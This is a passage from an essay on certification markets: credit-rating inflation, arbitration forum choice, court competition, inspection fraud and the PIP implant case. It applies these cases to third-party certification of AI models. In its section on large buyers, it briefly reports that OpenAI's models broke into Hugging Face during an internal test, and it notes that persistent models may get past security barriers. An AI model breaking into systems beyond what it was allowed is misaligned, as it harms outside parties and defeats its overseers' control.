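Some of this may have been honest error. Suppose a pool holds two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if the loans default independently, but 10% if they always default together. A nationwide fall in house prices makes loans default together, and *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) says that models that missed this were a main cause of the disaster, though it offers only anecdotal evidence. But the agencies were also under pressure to make errors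 that suited their clients.

### Payment

For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's caught up.

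S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring higher fees. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered a bond's yield by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

A rise of a fifth of a category is much smaller than the fall from AAA to junk. It may not have made the ratings less accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. One possible reason is that, as Becker and Milbourn note, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays.

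The comparison also covers only one switch to charging issuers, in a market where bank rules already rewarded high ratings. It can't show what effect charging issuers would have if no law gave ratings extra value.

### Competition

A third agency, Fitch, had existed since 1913 but stayed much smaller than Moody's and S&P until the 1990s. Becker and Milbourn studied how the two larger agencies' corporate bond ratings changed as Fitch grew. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry.

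This let Becker and Milbourn compare industries while allowing for trends that affected all of them. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Allowing for differences between companies reduced the figure to about one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. In one test, where Fitch had a small market share, companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as higher-rated companies to default within three years, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large. Bond yields also followed the ratings less closely.

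Becker and Milbourn could largely rule out ratings shopping, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. They think competition reduced the profit the older agencies expected from a good reputation. This is the mechanism in Klein and Leffler's model, where a firm with no premium to lose has no reason to stay honest.

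Fitch didn't grow at random, though, so other differences between industries could explain the results. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where demand for credit was booming. They also found that company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't harder to rate. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. This weakens Becker and Milbourn's case that competition inflated corporate ratings.

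Evidence from other markets is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found insurers' ratings improved after S&P entered a market that had only one agency. That research, published as *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), argues that a lone agency groups companies into broad classes, which gives a newcomer an opportunity to enter. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

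*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined CDOs, where the failures were much larger, starting with 2,790 deals from 1997 to 2007. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had only shopped for favorable ratings, a deal rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a deal rated AAA by only one, because it had met both agencies' standards.

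Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they accepted a yield about 0.05 percentage points lower on deals that both agencies had rated. But deals with one rating did better, with only about 0.28 times the odds of an event of default, which is a formal notice that a deal has broken its terms, for example by missing an interest payment.

Griffin and colleagues examined the agencies' assumptions for 716 deals that both had rated. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet the two agencies almost always gave AAA ratings to the same tranches.

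Moody's and S&P reached agreement partly by departing from their own models. If Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved about 7% more than its own model supported. Moody's also moved towards S&P, but by about half as much.

The larger an agency's adjustment to its model's result, the larger the later downgrades tended to be. Deals adjusted for good reasons should have held up well, so this is strong evidence of catering. Testimony from Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, supports it. He told the inquiry commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency.

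However, only about 11% of the deals had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and those deals may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't measure. *Credit Rating Crisis* found the opposite, that single-rated tranches were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues point out that this paper examined the assets inside CDOs instead of the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

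The study compares deals, not markets with different numbers of agencies, so it can't show that a monopoly would have been stricter. It also doesn't rule out ratings shopping as a cause, because S&P had a reason to match Moody's if the banker could otherwise drop it from the deal.

### Law

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, developed the idea of the regulatory licence, the extra value that a rating gets from the law. According to Manns, Partnoy called overdependence on ratings a primary cause of the crisis and wanted governments to stop requiring them.

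Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that regulation gave the agencies captive customers, and that the agencies exploited this by charging issuers. Investors could then read the issuers' ratings for free, which made it harder for independent analysts to sell them better ones. A defender of private law could use this account to argue that the ratings failure of 2008 is weak evidence of how a free market in certificates would behave.

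The dates fit this argument only loosely. Bank rules rewarded high ratings from the 1930s, but the agencies went on charging investors for about forty more years. Moody's and S&P had also begun charging issuers before the SEC created its category of recognized rating agencies in 1975. The law may have made issuers more willing to pay, but it doesn't explain why the agencies started charging them when they did. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) reviews the research on how ratings became inflated and attributes the inflation mainly to issuer payment.

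*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) combines the two causes in one model. Issuers in the model pay for their ratings, and agencies still generally publish informative ones. But if regulation makes a high rating valuable enough, the agency may stop gathering information and sell high ratings.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. An agency can rate 100 bonds, of which 60 are good, and examining each one costs it 1. An honest high rating is worth 5 to the issuer of a good bond, because investors then pay more for the bond. If the agency examines every bond, gives high ratings only to the good ones and charges 5 for each of those ratings, it earns 60 × 5 − 100 = 200. If it gave every bond a high rating without examining any, the ratings would be worthless and nobody would pay for them.

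Now suppose a law lets banks set aside less capital against any bond with a high rating, which makes the rating worth an extra L to any issuer. An agency that works honestly earns 200 + 60L, while one that rates every bond highly earns 100L. Once L is more than 5, the agency earns more if it stops examining bonds. If the bonds are more complicated and cost 2 each to examine, this happens once L is more than 2.5. The same law can therefore make ratings of complex bonds unreliable while ratings of simple bonds remain sound.

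The investors in this example know that the rating is uninformative and want it only for the legal benefit. Real investors seem to have known less. Griffin and colleagues found that yields at issuance didn't reflect the agencies' adjustments, which suggests that buyers didn't know about them. They also cite Stanton and Wallace's research on commercial mortgage-backed securities, which supports the legal explanation. Law probably increased the demand for AAA ratings, but it doesn't explain the demand from buyers who believed them.

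### Why corporate bonds fared better

Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds have failed badly at times. Reason Foundation notes that the agencies rated Enron and WorldCom above junk until shortly before the companies went bankrupt. But corporate ratings did not collapse the way ratings of mortgage securities did, even though the same agencies issued both and the same kind of client paid for them.

| | Corporate bonds | Structured debt |
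|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The issuer | The issuer or the bank that arranges the deal |
| Do regulations reward a high rating? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the client avoid a bad rating? | Rarely, because S&P and Moody's publish one anyway | Often, by withholding information or dropping the agency |
| Can outsiders check the rating? | Partly, from public accounts | With difficulty |
| Can the client redesign the product to pass? | Only by changing its business or finances | Yes, before the sale |

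The client's power to avoid a bad rating explains the difference better than payment and law alone, since both markets had those. Becker and Milbourn note that S&P and Moody's can rate a company from its public accounts, so a company that refuses to pay gets a rating anyway. The arranger of a CDO could prevent an unpaid rating by withholding the details of the deal. Before 2010, the arranger could also pay a small fee to end its contract with an agency and hide the result, according to Griffin and colleagues.

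In the earlier condition for honesty, p ≥ s × q, q is the chance that a refused client finds a more lenient certifier and leaves. A company gained little by leaving S&P if S&P would publish the same rating anyway, so q was low. For a CDO, q could be high, as the example of Kolchinsky's banker shows.

Sibthorpe, an executive at Morningstar DBRS, which competes with the big agencies, confirms part of this in *Finishing What Congress Started*, although he wants more competition in corporate ratings. He says that changing agencies costs an issuer almost nothing between structured deals, but a great deal in corporate bonds. He regards easy switching as a benefit, but it also made a banker's threat to leave believable.

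Complexity also mattered, because CDOs had more room for honest error than corporate bonds and were harder for investors to check. The two markets differ in both complexity and the client's freedom to leave, so comparing them can't show how much of the damage came from each. But complexity alone wouldn't have made S&P's adjustments follow Moody's.

### What the reforms changed

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits and closer supervision. Manns thinks these measures worked against each other, because the act was meant to make ratings matter less but treated the agencies as a regulated industry. In 2013 he credited the SEC with better oversight, but issuers still chose and paid their rating agencies.

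Reason Foundation found the removal of ratings incomplete and complained that the new requirements made it more expensive to start an agency. Smaller agencies gained business in structured debt, according to Sibthorpe, but the old firms remained dominant in corporate bonds. S&P had rated 94% of the 5,588 investment-grade bonds he counted at the end of 2024, and Moody's had rated nearly 99%.

He blames this partly on private rules. Bond indexes and pension funds often accept ratings from only two or three named agencies, even where no law requires it. These rules can also create captive demand, and removing references to ratings from statutes doesn't eliminate the private rules.

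State insurance regulators moved in the opposite direction from Congress. They use a bond's rating to set how much capital an insurer must hold against it, and they coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Until 2021 the NAIC had six risk categories, with AAA and A− bonds in the same one. It then moved to twenty, so a difference of one notch (a single step in a rating) could change how much capital an insurer needed.

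### Ratings that only the buyer sees

Life insurers had meanwhile begun to use private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the party that pays for them. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, report that insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew tenfold to $478 billion by 2025. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information.

Drexler and Polacek tested this explanation by comparing insurers that the new capital rules would hurt more with those they would hurt less. Both groups should have cared about privacy, but the first had more to gain from generous ratings. After the NAIC proposed the change in 2017, the first group increased its use of private ratings more than the second did.

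The privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than similar bonds with public ratings. Part of this extra yield compensated buyers because the bonds were hard to sell, which a rating isn't meant to measure, so Drexler and Polacek also compared default rates. By that measure, the private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

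This finding is the best evidence that law can make ratings more lenient even when issuers don't pay for them. An investor who must hold capital against a bond may want a high rating as much as the issuer does. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that the quality of ratings has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. But private ratings are also secret, so the finding doesn't show that a capital rule would have had the same effect on public ratings.

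A separate 2026 study by three researchers at Columbia Business School similarly found that assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public rating, according to The Royal Gazette. The researchers estimated that insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year, Institutional Investor reported.

KBRA, an agency that rates private credit, objected that the researchers had counted accounting losses instead of defaults and had inferred rating inflation without measuring it directly (Insurance Business, *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*). KBRA has an interest in the outcome, but accounting losses do depend partly on judgement. Drexler and Polacek used defaults, so their results are harder to dismiss on this ground.

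The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* describes NAIC figures on 109 securities that moved to private ratings in 2023. Nearly all received a higher rating than the NAIC's own analysts had given them, by 2.74 notches on average. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. These figures probably overstate the typical gap, because an owner has most reason to seek a private rating when it thinks the NAIC's analysts were too harsh.

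In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge ratings they considered unreasonable, due to start in January 2026. KBRA (2026) reported in June that the start had been delayed. By September the NAIC was planning new checks on insurers' private credit, including its ratings, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).

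The SEC has also been examining Egan-Jones, a small agency that rates a large amount of private credit. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that investigators were looking into whether executives had let commercial interests influence its ratings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC separately questioned whether the firm had the money and management to produce sound ratings of government debt and asset-backed securities.

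In Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026), Egan-Jones's chief executive defended its accuracy by saying that when the two biggest agencies change their ratings of large public companies, they move towards Egan-Jones's ratings about 85% of the time. But he was describing ratings that nobody had asked Egan-Jones to produce, so the figure is evidence that its analysts can be good, but not that they stay strict when a client is paying.

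### What carries over to AI certificates

AI certificates that the law merely allows, such as the audits promised in the White House accord, have no regulatory licence. People valued Moody's first ratings without legal backing, but Moody sold his book to readers, whereas AI developers would pay for certificates about themselves. Without a legal reward, a developer has less reason to buy a certificate that nobody believes, but it can still shop for a favourable one if some readers will believe it. If insurers or large customers demand a certificate from any recognized firm, their rules could create the same captive demand as a law.

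If the law rewards certificates, even a reward much smaller than Ball's protection from lawsuits could make careless certification profitable, because frontier models, like complicated bonds, are expensive to examine. The insurance reform suggests that finer grades may not solve this. Finer grades match rewards to risk more closely only if they are accurate, and they give clients a reason to seek every extra notch.

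The pressure could be greatest when the law requires a certificate, as Illinois will from 2028. A developer that legally needs an audit will pay for one even if no customer reads it. A legal requirement can also make it harder for a developer to escape a bad result, but only if the developer must disclose every audit it begins, including those it abandons.

Corporate bonds had a further safeguard. S&P and Moody's could rate a company without its consent because companies publish detailed accounts. AI developers can keep their training records and internal tests private, so in this respect they are closer to the arrangers of CDOs. A law requiring developers to publish more of this information would let a certifier issue an opinion that the developer had neither requested nor paid for.

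## Whether the people at risk help choose the certifier

An unsolicited opinion on an AI system is useful partly because the developer didn't choose who wrote it. In Friedman's scheme, both protection agencies must agree on a court, but an AI developer can hire a certifier without anyone else's agreement. The people its model might harm are not parties to the contract, and most will never hear of it.

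Defenders of private courts rely heavily on joint choice. Caplan and Stringham argue in *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes* that a court must serve its customers if they can choose another, and that two parties who name a court in their contract must both expect to gain from it. Their best example is the Visa card network, whose member banks agree to let a Visa committee settle their disputes. The committee allows no appeals, and the banks can't attend their own hearings. They accept this because the process is cheap and its errors even out over many cases. A bank that is the claimant in one case and the defendant in the next also has little to gain from a committee that favours claimants.

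Caplan and Stringham admit in a footnote that disputes between strangers are harder to deal with. Two people who never made a contract have no agreed court, and each may shop for an arbitrator who favours their side. They answer that most people would meet on private property whose owner sets the rules. Two students who fight at a college, for example, both accepted its courts when they enrolled. They concede that this wouldn't easily cover a trespasser, and an AI model that breaks into another company's computers is a trespasser.

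### When one side knows the judges better

Customers who open an account with an American stockbroker must agree to take any dispute to arbitration run by FINRA, the industry's regulator. FINRA draws a list of possible arbitrators at random, and the customer and the broker have a formally equal say in choosing from it. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking hears the case.

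*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) tested whether this equality is real by comparing different arbitrators' awards in similar cases, using 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the full lists from which the two sides had chosen. Industry-friendly arbitrators were about 50% more likely to be picked than consumer-friendly ones on the same list. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, friendliness to the industry should not have affected an arbitrator's chances of being picked.

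An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten arbitrators are numbered from 1, the most generous to customers, to 10, the most generous to brokers, and each side may strike four. If both sides know the numbers, the broker strikes 1 to 4 and the customer strikes 7 to 10, which leaves the two moderates, 5 and 6. If only the broker knows them and the customer has to strike at random, the numbers of the remaining arbitrators average 7.5. The broker then ranks those who remain, which pushes the likely choice higher still.

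Customers who hired lawyers specializing in these disputes got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators chosen when customers represented themselves. Arbitrators may differ in expertise, and both sides may want the experts, but this gap fits a difference in what customers know about the arbitrators better than a difference in the arbitrators' expertise.

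FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, so they also have a reason to avoid being struck. If only brokers know who is generous, every arbitrator gains by being slightly less generous than the others. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to their data and estimated that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that difference is due to brokers' skill at striking names, and 40% to competition making the whole pool friendlier to brokers, which a customer can't avoid by hiring a good lawyer.

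These estimates depend on the model, because nobody can observe what an arbitrator would have awarded without considering their career. Under the model, some obvious reforms could backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by about $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from being chosen for a case. Letting both sides strike more names would also hurt customers.

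This is fairly favourable to Friedman's plan. His protection agencies would deal with the same courts repeatedly and have the means to study them, so they resemble unions and employers more than brokers' customers. Egan and colleagues cite earlier research that found arbitrators in labour disputes to be nearly interchangeable, because each side removes anyone known to favour the other. Arbitrators competing for work then move towards the middle.

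The evidence suggests that letting a consumer group strike AI certifiers from a list would achieve little if developers knew far more about how each certifier behaves. The group would need staff who follow certifiers' work from case to case, as the specialist lawyers follow arbitrators.

### Consent in the small print

Credit card customers had less say than brokers' customers. Many card contracts named the National Arbitration Forum, a private company, to settle disputes. The card company wrote the contract, and the customer could sign it or go without the card.

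The Minnesota Attorney General sued the Forum in July 2009 for presenting itself as neutral. According to the complaint, the Forum had a vice president of "clause placement" and paid staff commissions for persuading companies to name it in their contracts. A presentation to one financial company described customers who "ask you to explain what Arbitration is then basically hand you the money". The complaint also alleged that a group of New York investment funds had invested $42 million in the Forum while controlling a large debt collector. Nearly 60% of the Forum's 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006 were filed by law firms whose collection business that group later acquired.

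The Forum denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It settled in less than a week, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009), and agreed to stop handling consumer cases.

Critics often cited the Forum's results, but an honest arbitrator and a biased one could produce similar totals, because most people whom a card company pursues probably do owe the money. Consumers had lost nearly 94% of the Forum's credit card disputes, according to a report described in Public Citizen's *Chamber Research Flawed; Empirical Studies Prove That Arbitration Harms Consumers* (2008). The Forum replied that lenders won 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court, as Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009) reported. Congressional staff who read hundreds of the Forum's files found that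 virtually all were debt claims brought by creditors (House Domestic Policy Subcommittee, *Arbitration Abuse*, 2009). According to a rival staff report from the House Oversight Committee (2012), consumers also do very badly in court.

The stronger evidence against the Forum is that creditors chose it and brought it nearly all its business. Caplan and Stringham did not discuss this problem, although their figure for how many large companies use arbitration came from a paper the Forum published.

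Mises Daily's *Law without the State* makes the anarchist argument that if a big employer bribed the arbitration agency named in its contracts, newspapers would report the unfair rulings and workers would move to firms that used a better agency. The Forum's history gives little support to this. Public Citizen published its criticism in September 2007, but the Forum was still the country's largest arbitrator of consumer debts when Minnesota sued it almost two years later. Several of the biggest card companies had used it, and few people choose a credit card by its arbitration clause.

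An anarchist could fairly reply that the Forum depended on the state, because its standard clause let government courts enforce its awards. In Friedman's scheme, the cardholder's protection agency would have had to accept the Forum first. This reply defends Friedman's courts, but not a plan in which developers choose their certifiers and nobody represents the public.

### Courts that plaintiffs choose

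In some public courts, one side alone has chosen the judge. For centuries, three English courts (King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer) could hear many of the same cases, and the plaintiff chose which one to use. The judges earned fees from each case they heard. In *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, Klerman (2007) argues that they therefore made the law more favorable to plaintiffs.

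In 1799 Parliament took the fees away from most of these judges, so Klerman could compare their decisions before and after. He used the tort and contract cases that modern historians treat as important. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 cases from 1600 to 1798 and 57% of the 203 from 1800 to 1872.

The drop fits his argument, but the plaintiffs' share had already fallen to 54% in the last quarter of the 18th century, while judges still earned fees. Klerman attributes this earlier fall to nine cases from one court, all cited by one historian. A second law, which took fees from two chief judges in 1825, had no visible effect. When he compared all reported cases from the years just before and after 1799, the overall change was small and could have been due to chance. *Rivalry and superior dispatch* is more favourable to the old system and emphasizes that in many areas of law the parties consented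 to the courts' competition.

American patent law provides clearer evidence. Until at least 2015, a patent owner could sue most large companies in almost any federal district. The Eastern District of Texas has no major city or technology firm, and in 2003 it was not among the ten busiest districts for patent cases. By 2014 it had 28% of the country's patent suits, and 44% in the first half of 2015, according to *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016).

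Klerman and Reilly argue that the district's judges attracted these suits by changing procedure. The accused company usually hopes for summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial. From 2000 to mid-2015, only 0.8% of patent cases in the district ended that way, against 3.7% elsewhere. Patent owners also won 72% of jury trials there, compared with 61% nationally. When filing, plaintiffs could choose a town from a menu, which gave them fairly high odds of getting the judge they wanted.

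The judges earned fixed salaries, so the extra cases brought them no fees. Klerman and Reilly think the judges wanted business for local hotels and law firms as well as prestige for themselves, and one judge said openly that he had "sought out patent cases". A rule like California's, which bans fees that depend on an audit's result, would not remove such motives. An assessor may want a famous client or early access to a new model even if the fee is the same whatever it finds.

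Most judges didn't try to attract patent cases, but plaintiffs took their cases to the few who did. *Forum Crowding* describes a later example, one federal judge in the Western District of Texas who had more than 800 patent cases in 2021, nearly a quarter of the national total. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) report that scholars have found judges seeking cases in fields from bankruptcy to antitrust. Similarly, nine strict certifiers would not protect people from weak AI models if the developers of those models could all go to a lenient tenth.

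Klerman and Reilly expect competition between courts to cause harm when one side chooses the court alone, but they don't object to it in general. When two companies name a court in a contract, both want one that is fair and quick, and New York attracted such cases by offering expert judges and efficient procedures. One of their examples of one-sided choice is internet domain name disputes, where the trademark owner picks the arbitration company. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) noted that the National Arbitration Forum kept that business after its settlement.

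### Nozick on risks to strangers

Unlike a domain owner, who at least gets to argue the case, a bystander who may be harmed by an AI model has no hearing before the harm occurs. The question is therefore what risks people may impose on strangers who haven't agreed to them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to injure each other as long as they pay full compensation. One reason he gave is that if anybody could break your arm for a price, you would fear it even if it never happened, and nobody would compensate you for the fear. He also objected that compensation which only makes up the victim's loss leaves all the gain with the person who did the harm, whereas a victim who had been asked first could have bargained for a share.

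Risky acts are harder, because driving a car or running a mine puts strangers at some risk. Requiring every stranger's consent would stop most of ordinary life. Nozick therefore allowed many risky acts if those who do them compensate the people they harm, and he allowed a community to forbid acts that are too dangerous. But if the community forbids someone an ordinary and important activity, such as when it bars a person with epilepsy from driving, it must compensate that person for the disadvantage, though it owes nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people.

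Nozick didn't say exactly how much risk is too much. His approach also depends on the developer being able to compensate the people it harms, which it can't do if they die or if the damage exceeds everything it owns. Releasing a frontier model is not an ordinary activity like driving, so his principle would probably not require the public to compensate a developer for a delay. A small business that could no longer use its usual software might have a better claim.

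He also argued that people may resist being judged by an unreliable procedure, and that a protection agency could publish a list of the procedures it accepts. An agency could also list the safety certificates it accepts.

### A bank that buys and a town that doesn't

Suppose a developer sells a model to a bank after a certifier chosen by the developer has passed it. The model could make faulty payments, which would cost the bank $50 million. It could also break into the computers of a nearby town's waterworks, which would cost the town $200 million. The town is not a customer of the developer or the certifier. The certifier could add a test for either danger, and each test would cost $400,000 a year. All the figures are invented.

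| Extra test | Yearly chance of failure, without and with the test | Expected yearly saving to the bank | Expected yearly saving to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 2%, falling to 1% | $500,000 | None |
| Break-ins | 1%, falling to 0.5% | None | $1 million |

The bank will insist on the payments test, even if it has to pay for it through a higher price. Neither the bank nor the developer has a reason to buy the break-in test, although it is worth more in total. Even an honest certifier can issue a certificate that leaves out the risk to the town.

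Under polycentric law, the town would have a protection agency. After a break-in, that agency could take the developer to a court that the developer's own agency had already accepted. If the developer expected to pay the full $200 million, the break-in test would save it $1 million a year on average, and it would buy the test without being asked. If the developer owned only $50 million, it couldn't lose more than that, so the test would save it $250,000 a year, which is less than the test costs.

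The town's agency could instead object in advance:

1. It announces which certifiers' break-in tests it accepts.
2. It tells the developer's agency that it won't recognize any other certificate as evidence that the developer took care.
3. If the developer goes ahead without an accepted certificate, the town's agency asks the agreed court to keep the model off any network that reaches the waterworks.
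4. The developer can buy the test, pay the town to accept the risk, or defend its existing certificate before the court.

The developer would still choose its certifier alone, but a court that both sides had chosen would decide how much weight to give the certificate. This is probably polycentric law's best answer to the problem of bystanders. The two sides could also make a deal, because a test that costs $400,000 is worth $1 million to the town. Who pays depends on the court's rules. If the court lets the developer run the model until it does damage, the town may have to pay for its own protection.

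The answer works less well when a model endangers many places at once. If the $1 million benefit were spread evenly across the customers of 10,000 agencies, roughly the number Friedman expected, each agency's customers would together gain $100 a year. No agency would hire an expert to examine a certificate for that amount, and each would hope that another did. But if every agency could block the model, any one of them could hold out for a large payment.

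Agencies could share the cost by publishing a joint list of certifiers they accept. An association would have to manage the list, which again raises Cowen's worry about cartels. But the list would at least give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifiers.

The town also has to know that the model exists and can reach its residents. *Law without the State* suggests that neighbourhoods might refuse entry to uninsured visitors, but a guard at the entrance can't check software that arrives over the internet.

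### When a large buyer can stand in for the public

AI developers have no protection agencies, but they do have large customers. A bank, for example, can demand a stricter certifier and has the money and staff to check the certifier's work. Whether this helps other people at risk depends on what the bank itself could lose.

The bank is a good substitute for the people at risk when the same weakness threatens both. If a model that can break into the waterworks is also likely to leak the bank's customer records, the bank will pay for the break-in test to protect itself. In the example, the test would have to save the bank more than $400,000 a year. The bank would also have more reason to pay for the test if a court could hold it liable for damage done by a model it was running.

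Banks as a group may want broader certificates than a single bank would. Each bank uses its own model but could also be harmed by its rivals' models, much as Visa's members are claimants in some cases and defendants in others. Banks therefore have a reason to agree on certificates that cover break-ins at other banks. Waterworks and hospitals would benefit only if the same tests happened to protect them.

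The bank's interests differ from the town's when the danger falls entirely on outsiders, as it would if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon. They also differ when the risky quality is useful to the bank. A model that keeps trying until it gets past an obstacle may finish more of the bank's work, but it may also be more likely to get past a security barrier. Even where the bank would otherwise share the town's interest in testing, the developer can weaken that interest by promising to cover the bank's losses.

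Some models are dangerous before anyone buys them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, so a bank's checks on the products it bought would not have covered that test. Large customers could affect that kind of risk only by also demanding a certificate for the developer's internal work, and the protection they paid for would go mostly to other people.

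## Whether false certificates are found out

A lax certifier loses business only if somebody notices that a certified product has failed and traces the failure to the certificate. The certifier's clients also have to care, and some prefer a lenient certifier. Markets for certificates differ on all three points.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

Many governments require exhaust tests for cars and license private garages to do them. A false pass saves the car's owner a repair bill, but everyone breathes the extra pollution, and nobody can trace it to a particular garage.

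*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) compared private vehicle inspections in California with roadside tests that state officials gave to about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year. After adjusting for differences between the cars, about 20% failed the private inspections, compared with about 40% in the roadside tests. The only exception was recent models tested at new-car dealers, where owners had little to fear from failing because a warranty covered the repairs.

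Garages also earn money from repairs, which could have tempted them to fail good cars instead. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, Hubbard (2001) found that they had a stronger incentive to pass cars. Owners were 30% more likely to choose a garage where their car had passed before than one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profit. Regulators had stopped anyone from publishing each garage's failure rate, but reputation still worked well enough that stricter garages lost customers.

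*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests in New York State from 2007 to 2010 to examine whether competition makes this worse. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. On average, 93% of cars passed, and the pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each extra garage within 0.2 miles. That is a small effect, about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

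Other details suggest that cheating caused the rise. Having rivals nearby didn't raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. The rules made it easier to pass a faulty car built before 2001 by erasing its stored fault codes, and the effect of competition showed up almost entirely in these older cars. Garages in their first year of business responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did, which is a bad sign for AI, where many certifiers will be new.

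*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. When a new firm entered, the share of older cars that passed the exhaust test at existing firms rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the failure rate. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by then. Air pollution rose by about 20% in the areas that a new firm entered.

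Most of the change in Chile came when a monopoly ended, which may explain why the effect was small in New York, where many garages already had close rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they found almost no effect. If AI certification follows the same pattern, adding a second certifier to the market could do more damage than adding a tenth.

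To catch cheating garages, New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 garages' licences. A rough calculation using the earlier condition, p ≥ s × q, suggests this may not have been enough to deter cheating. About 7% of cars failed, and failing made an owner 11% less likely to return the next year, so s × q was about 0.8%. The revocations removed slightly less than that, about 0.6% of the garages in the study. A garage that cheated must have faced a higher risk than the average garage, so this doesn't prove that cheating paid.

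### The wrong gel

A woman with a breast implant has good reason to want a strict certifier, but she doesn't choose one. European law required implant makers to get certification from an approved outside body. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with an undeclared silicone gel, and state health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes clear evidence of the fraud in PIP's own records. In 2004 the company made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years together, without buying any of the approved gel. It deleted its purchases of the undeclared gel from its database but did not add false purchases of the approved gel.

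TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed the gap. PIP's staff hid the undeclared gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the judges concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud.

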